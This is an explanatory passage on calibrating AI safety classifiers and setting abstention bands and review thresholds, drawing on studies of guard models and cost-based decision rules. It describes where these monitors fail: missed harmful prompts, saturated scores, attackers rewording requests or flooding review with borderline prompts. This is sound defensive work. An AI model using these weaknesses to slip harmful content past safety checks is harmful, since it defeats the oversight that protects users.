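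Some scores that were meant to rate the response partly rated the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space and asked three versions of Llama Guard whether it was safe. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts, but between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones. No map from scores to probabilities can remove the prompt's influence, because the map's only input is the final score.

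The researchers fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones worded like harmful ones, and applied it to the other benchmarks. For Llama Guard on the prompts of WildGuardMix, this reduced ECE only from 28.6% to 26.0%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data reduced it to 19.9%, so the smaller set from the same dataset improved calibration more than the larger set from another.

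Even 19.9% is high, probably because Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix while firing on only 2.4% of the benign ones. Most harmful prompts scored below 0.5, and temperature scaling cannot move a score from below 0.5 to above it. Platt scaling might have done better, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

### Calibrating without labels

*Contextual calibration* estimates a guard's bias from an input with no content, such as a single space. Developers record the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for the blank input, divide the probabilities for every real input by them, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With *s* for the probability of "safe" on the blank input, the effect on the odds of harm is

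$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5, so a score of 0.30 becomes 0.80. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1 and the intercept taken from one blank prompt instead of labelled data.

The method assumes that a blank prompt should get a 0.5 probability of harm, but a blank prompt is harmless, and a good guard should rate it safe. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied WildGuard's predicted odds of harm by about 200 and raised its average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%.

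Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for the other five guards that judge prompts. This result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the seven prompt sets contain no benign prompts at all, and on those sets any correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. Without the two sets, the averages change as follows:

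| Guard | ECE before, five mixed sets | ECE after, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 18.1% | 33.7% |

Only two of the six guards improved. On responses, contextual calibration raised average ECE for seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. A team without labels could try it, but couldn't tell whether it had helped. Labelling even a modest sample of real traffic is a safer use of effort.

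### What calibration cannot change

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and contextual calibration are all *monotone* maps. If one input has a higher score than another, it also has a higher probability after calibration. For any such map *f* and any edges *l* and *u*,

$$l < f(\text{score}) < u \iff f^{-1}(l) < \text{score} < f^{-1}(u)$$

Every band on the calibrated probabilities is therefore also a band on the raw scores. Calibration tells developers where to put the edges, but it gives them no new bands to choose from. If harmful and benign inputs are mixed together at a raw score of 0.99, they are still mixed together after calibration, only at a different number. Isotonic regression can't improve the order either, and it loses some of it by creating ties. (Separate maps for separate kinds of content, such as one for hate speech and one for hacking, are an exception.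 They can change the order of inputs from different categories.)

Finding the right edges still matters. If a model needs a temperature of 6.2, edges at calibrated probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 correspond to raw scores of about 0.0002 and 0.995. If a developer instead put the edges at raw scores of 0.2 and 0.7, the band would be much narrower, and the classifier would pass or fire on many uncertain inputs.

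Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured calibration and ordering separately on the same inputs. The study draws on seven benchmarks:

- BeaverTails (prompts with replies, in many categories of harm)
- XSTest
- Ethics (everyday moral judgements)
- WildGuard (including jailbreak-style prompts)
- Aegis (prompts and interactions under a detailed safety policy)
- ToxiChat (offensive dialogue)
- ToxiGen (statements about social groups)

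Hu took 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each one. The score was the probability of "flag", renormalised over the two options. Hu reports that the models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last two columns show ECE before scaling, separately for benign and harmful items.

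| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction | Benign items | Harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.5× | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 5.0× | 26.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 4.1× | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 6.0× | 32.2% | 8.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 2.8× | 6.3% | 31.0% |
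| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 3.2× | 73.0% | 3.0% |

All the temperatures are well above 1, so every model was overconfident. Llama had the highest ECE even after scaling. This is probably because it fired on 85% of benign items, and temperature scaling can't move the probabilities for those items below 0.5.

The columns for benign and harmful items show which way each model errs. Llama looks almost perfect on harmful items because it fires on nearly everything, while OLMo, which missed 54% of harmful items, shows the opposite pattern. These columns don't test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would do badly on them. If it gives a score of 0.7 to a group of inputs, it is right about all the harmful ones and wrong about all the benign ones, so its accuracy within either class does not match its confidence.

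To measure the ordering, Hu ranked items by confidence and had each model abstain on the least confident. The selective risk at three levels of coverage was:

| Model | 100% coverage | 80% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
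| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Confidence helped every model, since abstaining at random would have left the risk the same as at 100% coverage. Temperature scaling has no effect on this table because it does not change the order of the items. After scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same ECE, at 4.8% and 5.1%, but when each abstained on half of the items, OLMo's error rate on the rest was nearly three times Qwen's. A team that compared only their calibration would have no reason to prefer Qwen.

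Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, these stated confidences were better calibrated than the token probabilities. OLMo's ECE was 4.0% with stated confidences and 12.7% with token probabilities. But the stated confidences were worse at ranking errors for all six, so a team that used them to choose inputs for review would catch fewer mistakes.

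Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. On six benchmarks, excluding Ethics, their average ECE ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping cases, the average ECE of the four guards was 13%.

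A fitted map is specific to the prompt as well as the model. When Hu swapped the letters of the "flag" and "do not flag" options, Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. A temperature fitted with the first prompt would have been wrong for the second.

### Scores with nothing in the middle

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can make their scores useless for setting an abstention band. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared one such guard with ResponseGuard, which reads the request, the reply and any image in a single pass and outputs a probability directly. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, so an abstention band between those values would contain at most about 0.2% of the inputs.

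This is probably because the written reasoning already determines the label. After a paragraph concluding that a reply is harmful, the next token is almost certain to be the label for "harmful", however close the original decision was. Generating the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts would still produce a unanimous vote on most inputs. When Na did this, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

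Saturated scores also cause problems when a classifier uses a single threshold. When Na allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its *recall*, the share of harmful inputs it catches. Temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. When ResponseGuard abstained on the least confident half of the cases, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

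Na tested only one reasoning guard, and Hu's results suggest that others may behave differently. Hu included a version of Llama that reasons before it answers, and read its score after the reasoning. The model was right 81.5% of the time, so if all its confidences had been close to 1, its ECE would have been about 18.5%. Its actual ECE was 10.9%, so a good many scores were less extreme. Developers can check how extreme their own guard's scores are by plotting a histogram of them before fitting anything.

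### Correcting for prevalence

Safety-Flag is about half harmful, as many test sets are, but harmful inputs may be a tiny share of real traffic. A probability calibrated on a balanced set is then far too high. If π is the prevalence in the calibration set and π′ the prevalence in the traffic, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

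A probability of 0.90 is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. If half of the calibration set is harmful but only 1% of the traffic is, the odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the calibration set and 1 to 99 in the traffic. The corrected odds are then 9 × 1/99, or about 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose the calibration set has 500 harmful and 500 benign inputs, and 90 of the harmful ones (18%) and 10 of the benign ones (2%) get a score of 0.90. In 100,000 inputs from the traffic, 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are benign, so at the same rates 180 harmful and 1,980 benign inputs get this score. The harmful share is 180 out of 2,160, or 0.083.

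| Probability on a half-harmful set | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At 1% prevalence, a band from 0.2 to 0.7 corresponds to probabilities between 0.961 and 0.996 on the balanced set. An input that looked almost certainly harmful in testing may therefore belong in the band. The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it is another monotone map and doesn't change the order of the inputs. It can't correct a probability of exactly 1, which isotonic regression may produce, because the odds are infinite and multiplying them has no effect.

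The correction allows the mix of harmful and benign inputs to change, but assumes that scores within each class are distributed the same way in the traffic as in the calibration set. Benchmarks often violate this assumption because their benign examples are deliberately difficult. XSTest's harmless prompts are worded to look harmful, whereas most real users ask about recipes or spreadsheets. If only 0.2% of benign traffic got the score in the example, instead of 2%, the 180 harmful inputs would share it with 198 benign ones, and the true probability would be 0.48 instead of 0.083. Attackers can cause the opposite error by rewording their requests. If only 1.8% of harmful inputs then get this score, instead of 18%, the true probability falls to about 0.009.

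## How are the two edges of the band set?

When the probabilities of harm are calibrated, three costs determine both edges. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive, *M* the cost of a miss (a false negative) and *A* the cost of abstaining. *A* includes the second stage's time, the delay to the user and, on average, the second stage's own mistakes. Correct decisions cost nothing. An input with probability of harm *p* then has these expected costs:

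$$\text{pass: } pM \qquad \text{fire: } (1-p)F \qquad \text{abstain: } A$$

The classifier should choose the cheapest. Passing costs no more than abstaining when *pM* ≤ *A*, and firing costs no more than abstaining when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *A*. Solving for *p* gives the lower and upper edge:

$$l = \frac{A}{M}, \qquad u = 1-\frac{A}{F}$$

Suppose a missed attack is as bad as ten blocked students, and a review is a fifth as bad as one blocked student. Then *F* = 1, *M* = 10 and *A* = 0.2, and the edges are 0.02 and 0.80.

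| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of firing | Cost of abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | pass |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | abstain |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | fire |

Without a band, the classifier should fire when (1 − *p*)*F* is below *pM*, so the single threshold is *F*/(*F* + *M*), or about 0.091. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) derives the same threshold. The question about the office network has a probability of 0.40, so the classifier would fire on it, with an expected loss of 0.60, compared with a loss of 0.20 for abstaining.

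A band exists only if the lower edge is below the upper one, which requires

$$A < \frac{FM}{F+M}$$

In the example, the limit on the loss from abstaining is 10/11, or about 0.91. At that limit, the two edges meet at 0.091, the single threshold. If the loss were 0.95, the formulas would put the lower edge at 0.095 and the upper edge at 0.05, which is the wrong order. For an input at 0.07, passing and firing would then both have a lower expected loss than abstaining, so the classifier should go back to the single threshold.

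### Why a band around 0.5 is usually wrong

If both errors have a loss of 1, the rule reduces to Chow's, and an abstention loss of 0.2 gives a symmetric band from 0.2 to 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability outside this band doesn't affect the decision, which is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

With *M* at 10, a symmetric band from 0.2 to 0.8 has the right upper edge, but its lower edge is ten times too high. Given 1,000 inputs that each have a 0.10 probability of being an attack, a classifier with this band passes them all and misses 100 attacks, at a cost of 1,000. Abstaining on them would cost 200. Even with no band, the classifier would do better on these inputs, because it would fire on all of them at a cost of 900.

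### When abstaining costs more for harmful inputs

A reviewer who makes mistakes may let an attack through, which is much more expensive than wasting a few minutes on a student. The cost of abstaining then depends on the input's true class. With *A*ₕ for harmful inputs and *A*ᵦ for benign ones, abstaining has an expected cost of *pA*ₕ + (1 − *p*)*A*ᵦ, and the edges become

$$l = \frac{A_b}{A_b + M - A_h}, \qquad u = \frac{F - A_b}{F - A_b + A_h}$$

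These formulas assume that abstaining on an input costs less than getting it wrong, whichever class it belongs to. A band exists when

$$\frac{A_h}{M} + \frac{A_b}{F} < 1$$

Suppose a review takes 0.1 in staff time, and the reviewer releases 10% of harmful inputs and blocks 5% of benign ones. Then *A*ₕ is 0.1 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.1, and *A*ᵦ is 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. The lower edge hardly moves, from 0.02 to 0.017, but the upper edge falls from 0.80 to 0.44. The classifier now fires on an input at 0.60, because the risk that the reviewer would release a harmful input outweighs the benefit of review to a benign user.

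The condition also rules out some second stages, such as a default rule that blocks every abstained input. Under that rule, *A*ᵦ is at least *F*, so no band can produce a net benefit.

The robot gate in *CATWAY* uses this general form. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking a question carries a penalty of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes when the probability of "unsafe" is below 1/19 (about 0.053) and refuses when it is above 0.60. The extra penalty of 1 for asking about an unsafe instruction corresponds to a 1-in-20 chance that the robot gives in to an insistent user and incurs the penalty of 20.

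The paper notes that a higher cost for unsafe execution leaves the refusal region unchanged, so the robot asks more but does not refuse more. At a cost of 100, the lower edge falls to about 0.01. This result assumes that the cost of asking stays fixed. If the robot still gave in one time in 20, asking about an unsafe instruction would cost 1 + 100/20 = 6, and the upper edge would fall from 0.60 to 0.33.

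### How miscalibration moves the edges

Suppose an overconfident guard model needs a temperature of 3, near the low end of the range Hu found. A developer skips calibration and sets the edges at raw scores of 0.02 and 0.80. Calibration would divide the log-odds by 3, which is the same as taking the cube root of the odds. A raw score of 0.02 has odds of 1 to 49, which become 1 to 3.66, or a true probability of 0.21. A raw score of 0.80 likewise corresponds to a true probability of 0.61.

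The band therefore covers true probabilities from 0.21 to 0.61 instead of 0.02 to 0.80. The shift in the lower edge causes most of the added expected cost. An input with a true probability of 0.10 gets a raw score of about 0.001, so the classifier passes it, at an expected cost of 1.0 instead of the 0.2 for abstaining. The classifier fires on an input with a true probability of 0.70, at an expected cost of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

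Ferrer measured the effect on loss in a simulation with 100,000 samples from two overlapping classes, one of which made up 90% of the data. Either kind of error had a loss of 1. Because the data were artificial, the true probabilities were available for comparison. To get miscalibrated scores, Ferrer halved the log-likelihoods and shifted them for one class.

| Cost of abstaining | Expected cost, calibrated | Abstained, calibrated | Expected cost, miscalibrated | Abstained, miscalibrated |
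|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 41.1% | 0.006 | 61.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 14.1% | 0.030 | 12.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.035 | 8.2% | 0.052 | 6.7% |
| 0.40 | 0.046 | 2.3% | 0.076 | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.047 | 0% | 0.079 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.047 | 0% | 0.079 | 0% |

When both errors cost 1, abstentions stop once the abstention cost exceeds 0.5, as the condition for a band predicts. At an abstention cost of 0.2, the miscalibrated scores with a band have a higher cost than the calibrated scores without one (0.052 against 0.047), so a team with the miscalibrated scores would gain more from calibrating them than from adding a band. In the table, the miscalibrated scores led to more abstentions only at an abstention cost of 0.01 and to slightly fewer at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, although Ferrer writes that they led to more at most costs. The number of abstentions is therefore a poor sign of whether the edges are right.

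The cost rule can also abstain on everything. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used costs of 0, 1 and 5, presumably for a correct decision, a deferral and an error. A fixed break-even rule deferred all the traffic in seven of the setups that prompted a language model. The paper describes this as a guardrail because it stops weak confidence signals from causing automatic mistakes, but a team would still be paying for a classifier that makes no decisions.

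*CATWAY* had a similar problem when it estimated probabilities only from a vote over ten sampled answers. The votes were often unanimous, so many instructions got exactly the same probability. For two of the six model configurations, even a 10–0 vote for "clear" left too much probability on the other conditions, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. Adding the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this.

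Developers can avoid relying on the probabilities by trying many pairs of edges on a calibration set and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this as choosing two points on the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of benign inputs flagged as the threshold moves. In theory, this method is equivalent to Chow's rule with unequal costs. In the IT ticket study, thresholds chosen on calibration data lowered the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule did poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. But developers have to repeat the search whenever the costs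 or the prevalence change.

Writing the costs into the model's prompt is a weaker substitute. *CATWAY* compared its gate with a prompt that stated the costs and asked for the cheapest action. On household tasks, the average cost per instruction was 0.57 with the prompt and 0.28 with the gate. In two new robot domains, the averages were 0.17 and 0.05, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six configurations. The gate also had an advantage, because it was fitted on 432 labelled examples and used eleven model calls per decision, while the prompt used one.

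### Setting edges from error targets

Some teams would rather choose an acceptable error rate than assign weights to errors. The simplest target is a limit on selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the classifier decides. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) illustrates this with two classes, low risk and high risk, whose scores follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier has to decide every case, the best rule is a single threshold at 1, which gets 15.9% of cases wrong. If it can abstain, it can reduce its selective risk to 5%.

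In this example, if the classes are equally common, the classifier has to abstain on everything between about 0.09 and 1.91, which is 43% of cases. It would have got 30% of those wrong, so the second stage receives a large and difficult workload. Ndaoud and colleagues stress that far fewer abstentions are often needed when the classes are further apart. With means of 0 and 3, for example, the error rate without abstentions would be 6.7%, and cutting it by the same proportion, to 2.1%, would require abstaining on about 17% of cases.

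To control the two kinds of error separately, a team can set a target for each class, such as firing on at most 1% of benign inputs (α) and passing at most 5% of harmful ones (β). The edges are then quantiles of the scores in the two classes:

$$u = Q_{\text{benign}}(1-\alpha), \qquad l = Q_{\text{harmful}}(\beta)$$

Here *Q*(*q*) is the score that a share *q* of the class falls below. In the example with means of 0 and 2, if low-risk inputs are benign and high-risk inputs are harmful, the upper edge is 2.33 and the lower edge is 0.36. The classifier then abstains on 35% of benign inputs and 58% of harmful ones.

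If harmful inputs had a mean score of 5, the lower edge would be 3.36, above the upper edge of 2.33. Any single threshold between 2.33 and 3.36 would then meet both targets, so the classifier wouldn't need to abstain. Under the cost rule, reversed edges instead mean that the penalty for abstaining is too high.

Class targets don't require costs or calibrated probabilities, because quantiles depend only on the order of the scores. They don't depend on prevalence either, since each rate is measured within one class. They do require enough labelled examples of both classes to estimate the extremes of each distribution, and those examples must resemble the traffic. The scores must also be spread out. A guard like Na's reasoning model, which scores almost every input at 0 or 1, may have no cutoff that gives a rate close to a 1% target.

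These targets don't limit how often the classifier abstains. With two edges, a team can set only two requirements, so it has to accept whatever abstention rate results. Ndaoud and colleagues also analyse a different pair of requirements, in which the team fixes one error rate and the share of abstentions, and chooses the edges that minimise the other error rate.

### Setting edges from review capacity

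A review team may have time for only so many inputs a day. If the costs of the two errors are known, the best use of that time is to review the inputs where a decision without review would be most expensive. The expected cost of the better of the two decisions is

$$\text{stake}(p) = \min\big(pM,\ (1-p)F\big)$$

The classifier ranks inputs by this number and abstains on as many as the reviewers can handle. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive in a day, with *F* = 1 and *M* = 10 as before:

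| Probability of harm | Inputs | Stake per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.015 | 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.05 |

If a review costs 0.2, the cost rule abstains on the four groups whose stake is above 0.2, which contain 4,800 inputs. If the reviewers can handle only 1,000 inputs, they should take the group at 0.10. Edges at 0.07 and 0.30 would select exactly that group, and the classifier would fire on the network question at 0.40.

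Ranking by closeness to 0.5 is a common alternative, but it wastes reviews here. It would select the 500 inputs at 0.40, the 300 at 0.75 and only 200 of the inputs at 0.10. Accurate reviews of these 1,000 inputs would avoid expected costs of 555, compared with 900 if all the reviews went to inputs at 0.10.

A capacity limit has the same effect as a higher cost of abstaining. The edges of 0.07 and 0.30 are what the cost rule would give if *A* were 0.7, although a review actually costs 0.2. Reviewing one more input from the 0.40 group would avoid a cost of 0.60, so hiring another reviewer would be worthwhile. If the team could handle 10,000 reviews, it should still stop at 4,800, because the next group has a stake of only 0.15, which is less than the cost of a review.

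Chow found the same relation when all errors are equally serious. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, about 30 of the last 100 inputs added to the band would have been errors.

A fixed capacity always gives a band unless the capacity is zero, and the band's edges cannot overlap. This method assumes that the day's traffic resembles the traffic used to set the edges. If an attacker sends thousands of borderline prompts, either the queue overflows or the band has to narrow just when the classifier is least reliable. A team can also limit abstentions separately for each class. When the error costs are unavailable, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* caps the share of each class that the classifier may abstain on and maximises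 the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the scores rank the two classes.

### Adding a margin to an existing threshold

A team that already has a threshold *t* may simply abstain on everything within a distance δ of it, so the edges are *t* − δ and *t* + δ. This takes almost no work and always gives a band. But it assumes that the two sides of the threshold deserve equal room, and under the cost rule they usually don't. Subtracting the single threshold from each edge gives

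$$t - l = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{FM}{F+M} - A\right), \qquad u - t = \frac{1}{F}\left(\frac{FM}{F+M} - A\right)$$

The band should therefore extend *M*/*F* times as far above the threshold as below it. In the running example, it extends 0.071 below the threshold of 0.091 and 0.709 above it. A symmetric margin is right only if the two errors are equally bad, in which case the threshold is 0.5.

A margin can also put an edge outside the range of possible probabilities. With a threshold of 0.091 and a margin of 0.1, the lower edge is −0.009, so the classifier never passes anything. Applying the margin to the log-odds prevents this, but it still places the edges at equal distances from the threshold, whereas the correct edges in the example are 1.6 below it and 3.7 above it in log-odds.

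### What if nobody knows the costs?

An obvious objection to the cost rule is that nobody can say how much harm a missed attack does. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, describe estimating losses as a main difficulty in applying the method. They assigned revenues and costs to eight types of oilfield and calculated when a company should drill, decline or investigate further. The edges varied with these values, from 0.11 and 0.20 for one type to 0.62 and 0.65 for another. With a 35% chance of oil, the company should drill in some fields and decline in others.

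An error in one cost does not move everything, however. The table shows what happens to the example when each cost doubles:

| Change | Lower edge | Upper edge | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.091 |
| *M* doubles to 20 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| *F* doubles to 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.167 |
| *A* doubles to 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.091 |

Doubling *M* moves the lower edge down by one percentage point and doesn't change the upper edge, but a lot of traffic may lie in that one point. On the day with 100,000 inputs, the 2,000 inputs at 0.015 would join the band, and the number of reviews would rise from 4,800 to 6,800. Estimates of *M* for a rare catastrophe might differ by a factor of 100, and the lower edges would then differ by the same factor.

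In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a content moderation system should send a language model's verdict to a person. They calculated the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, not counting harm to anyone but the company. At that ratio, a calibrated classifier with two labels and equal error costs would have no band, because review must cost less than 0.5 times as much as an error for a band to exist. Bachar and colleagues could still gain from escalation because they used a correctness model, which can judge a verdict more likely wrong than right.

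It may be easier to think of each edge as the number of inputs a team will review to prevent one error. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes Yao's two thresholds as tolerance levels for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. A lower edge of 0.02 means a team is willing to review 50 inputs to catch one attack, since *M*/*A* = 50. An upper edge of 0.80 means it is willing to review five probable attacks to spare one benign user. A team may be able to choose these numbers without putting a figure on the harm an attack would do.

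Every pair of edges implies a set of error costs, even if the team never states them. In the example with normal distributions, the targets of 1% and 5% put the edges at probabilities of 0.030 and 0.61 when prevalence is 10%. Under the cost rule, these edges are right if a miss is 13 times as bad as a false positive. At a prevalence of 1%, the same scores correspond to probabilities of 0.0028 and 0.125, and a miss would have to be about 315 times as bad. A team that keeps its targets while attacks become rarer is in effect treating each missed attack as far more serious than before.

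Ferrer recommends working out these implied costs before adopting a target. In one of Ferrer's hypothetical examples, a team insists on catching 95% of the cases it cares about because it considers misses very serious. It then finds that, for its classifier and data, this target is optimal only if a false positive is twice as bad as a miss, so it might well decide to aim higher.

The costs of the two errors can also affect which classifier to use. Hu compared content moderators by expected cost and found that the best one depended on how common harmful content was and on the ratio of the two costs.

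## How does the band change false positives and false negatives?

The following example is invented. A safety classifier handles 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. With one threshold, it passes 20 of the harmful inputs and fires on 198 of the benign ones. Its developers then put an abstention band around the threshold, with these results:

| Inputs | Decision rule | Pass | Abstain | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
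| 100 harmful | One threshold | 20 | – | 80 |
| 100 harmful | Band | 8 | 32 | 60 |
| 9,900 benign | One threshold | 9,702 | – | 198 |
| 9,900 benign | Band | 9,400 | 460 | 40 |

Misses fall from 20 to 8 and false positives from 198 to 40. In exchange, the classifier abstains on 492 inputs (32 attacks and 460 benign inputs), or 4.9% of the traffic. *Precision*, the share of fires that are right, rises from 80/278 (29%) to 60/100 (60%). But the classifier now stops only 60 attacks by itself instead of 80, and the other 20 depend on the second stage.

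The band works well here because it covers the inputs that the classifier was most likely to get wrong. With one threshold, the classifier passed 12 of the harmful inputs that are now in the band and fired on 158 of the benign ones, so it got 170 of the band's 492 inputs wrong, or 35%. Those 170 were 78% of all its errors, although the band holds less than 5% of the traffic.

### What each edge does

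Lowering the band's lower edge sends the second stage some inputs that the classifier would have passed, and any false negatives among them become abstentions. The number of false positives doesn't change, because the classifier still fires on the same inputs. Raising the upper edge turns some false positives into abstentions, along with some correct fires, and doesn't change the number of false negatives.

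Suppose that a lower lower edge adds 1,000 inputs to the band, including 2 harmful ones, and that a higher upper edge adds 50 inputs, including 20 harmful ones:

| Band | Misses | False positives | Abstentions | Precision | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 40 | 492 | 60% | 0.50% |
| Lower edge moved down | 6 | 40 | 1,492 | 60% | 0.54% |
| Upper edge moved up | 8 | 10 | 542 | 80% | 0.19% |

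The *unconditional* miss rate is the share of all harmful inputs that the classifier passes, and the unconditional false-positive rate is the share of all benign inputs on which it fires. Each depends on only one edge:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(p \le l \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = P(p \ge u \mid \text{benign})$$

Neither rate can rise as the band widens, because widening only moves inputs out of the Pass and Fire columns, and the totals of 100 and 9,900 stay the same. This holds only if the new band contains the old band or threshold. If a team replaces a threshold of 0.09 with a band from 0.2 to 0.7, inputs between 0.09 and 0.2 that used to trigger the safeguard will now pass, so misses may increase.

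Selective risk has no such guarantee. If the classifier makes *E* errors on *C* decided inputs, and a wider band removes *k* inputs containing *e* errors, then

$$\frac{E-e}{C-k} > \frac{E}{C} \quad\text{when}\quad \frac{e}{k} < \frac{E}{C}$$

Only 0.2% of the 1,000 inputs below the original lower edge were errors, compared with 0.50% of all decided inputs. Removing them therefore raised the error rate among the inputs still decided, although the classifier missed two fewer attacks. This can happen even with perfect calibration, since most of the remaining errors are false positives at the other end of the scale. Whether avoiding two missed attacks justifies 1,000 reviews depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how much work a review takes, which selective risk doesn't measure.

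### Which inputs go in the denominator?

With the original band, the classifier passes 8 of 100 harmful inputs, an unconditional miss rate of 8%. It commits on 68 of them, so its conditional miss rate is 8/68, or 11.8%. The choice of denominator matters less for false positives, since 40 out of 9,900 and 40 out of 9,440 are both about 0.4%.

The conditional and unconditional miss rates can move in different directions. When the upper edge moves up in the example, the classifier still passes 8 harmful inputs but now fires on only 40, so the conditional miss rate rises to 8/48, or 16.7%. The unconditional rate is more useful for estimating how many attacks get through before any review, while the conditional rate shows how far to trust the classifier when it makes a decision.

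Dropping abstentions from the denominator can also make a classifier look better than it is. In the example, a developer could report recall as 60% by counting abstentions as misses, 88% (60/68) by leaving them out, or 92% by counting them as catches. A reader who sees only "88% recall" might think the classifier stops 88 of every 100 attacks.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make a similar distinction for false positives and false negatives combined. They define *generalized risk* as the number of errors on decided inputs divided by the number of all inputs, including abstained ones. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, and in the example it is 48/10,000, or 0.48%. Like the two unconditional rates, it cannot rise as the band widens.

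Like selective risk, generalized risk usually weights misses and false positives equally. In *CorrectGuard*'s tests, Granite Guardian missed 59% of harmful inputs on average and fired on 10% of benign ones, so a selective risk of 10% for that guard could consist mostly of misses. In the invented example, equal weights would favour passing everything, which produces 100 errors, over the single threshold, which produces 218.

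*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any loss function, so misses can count for more:

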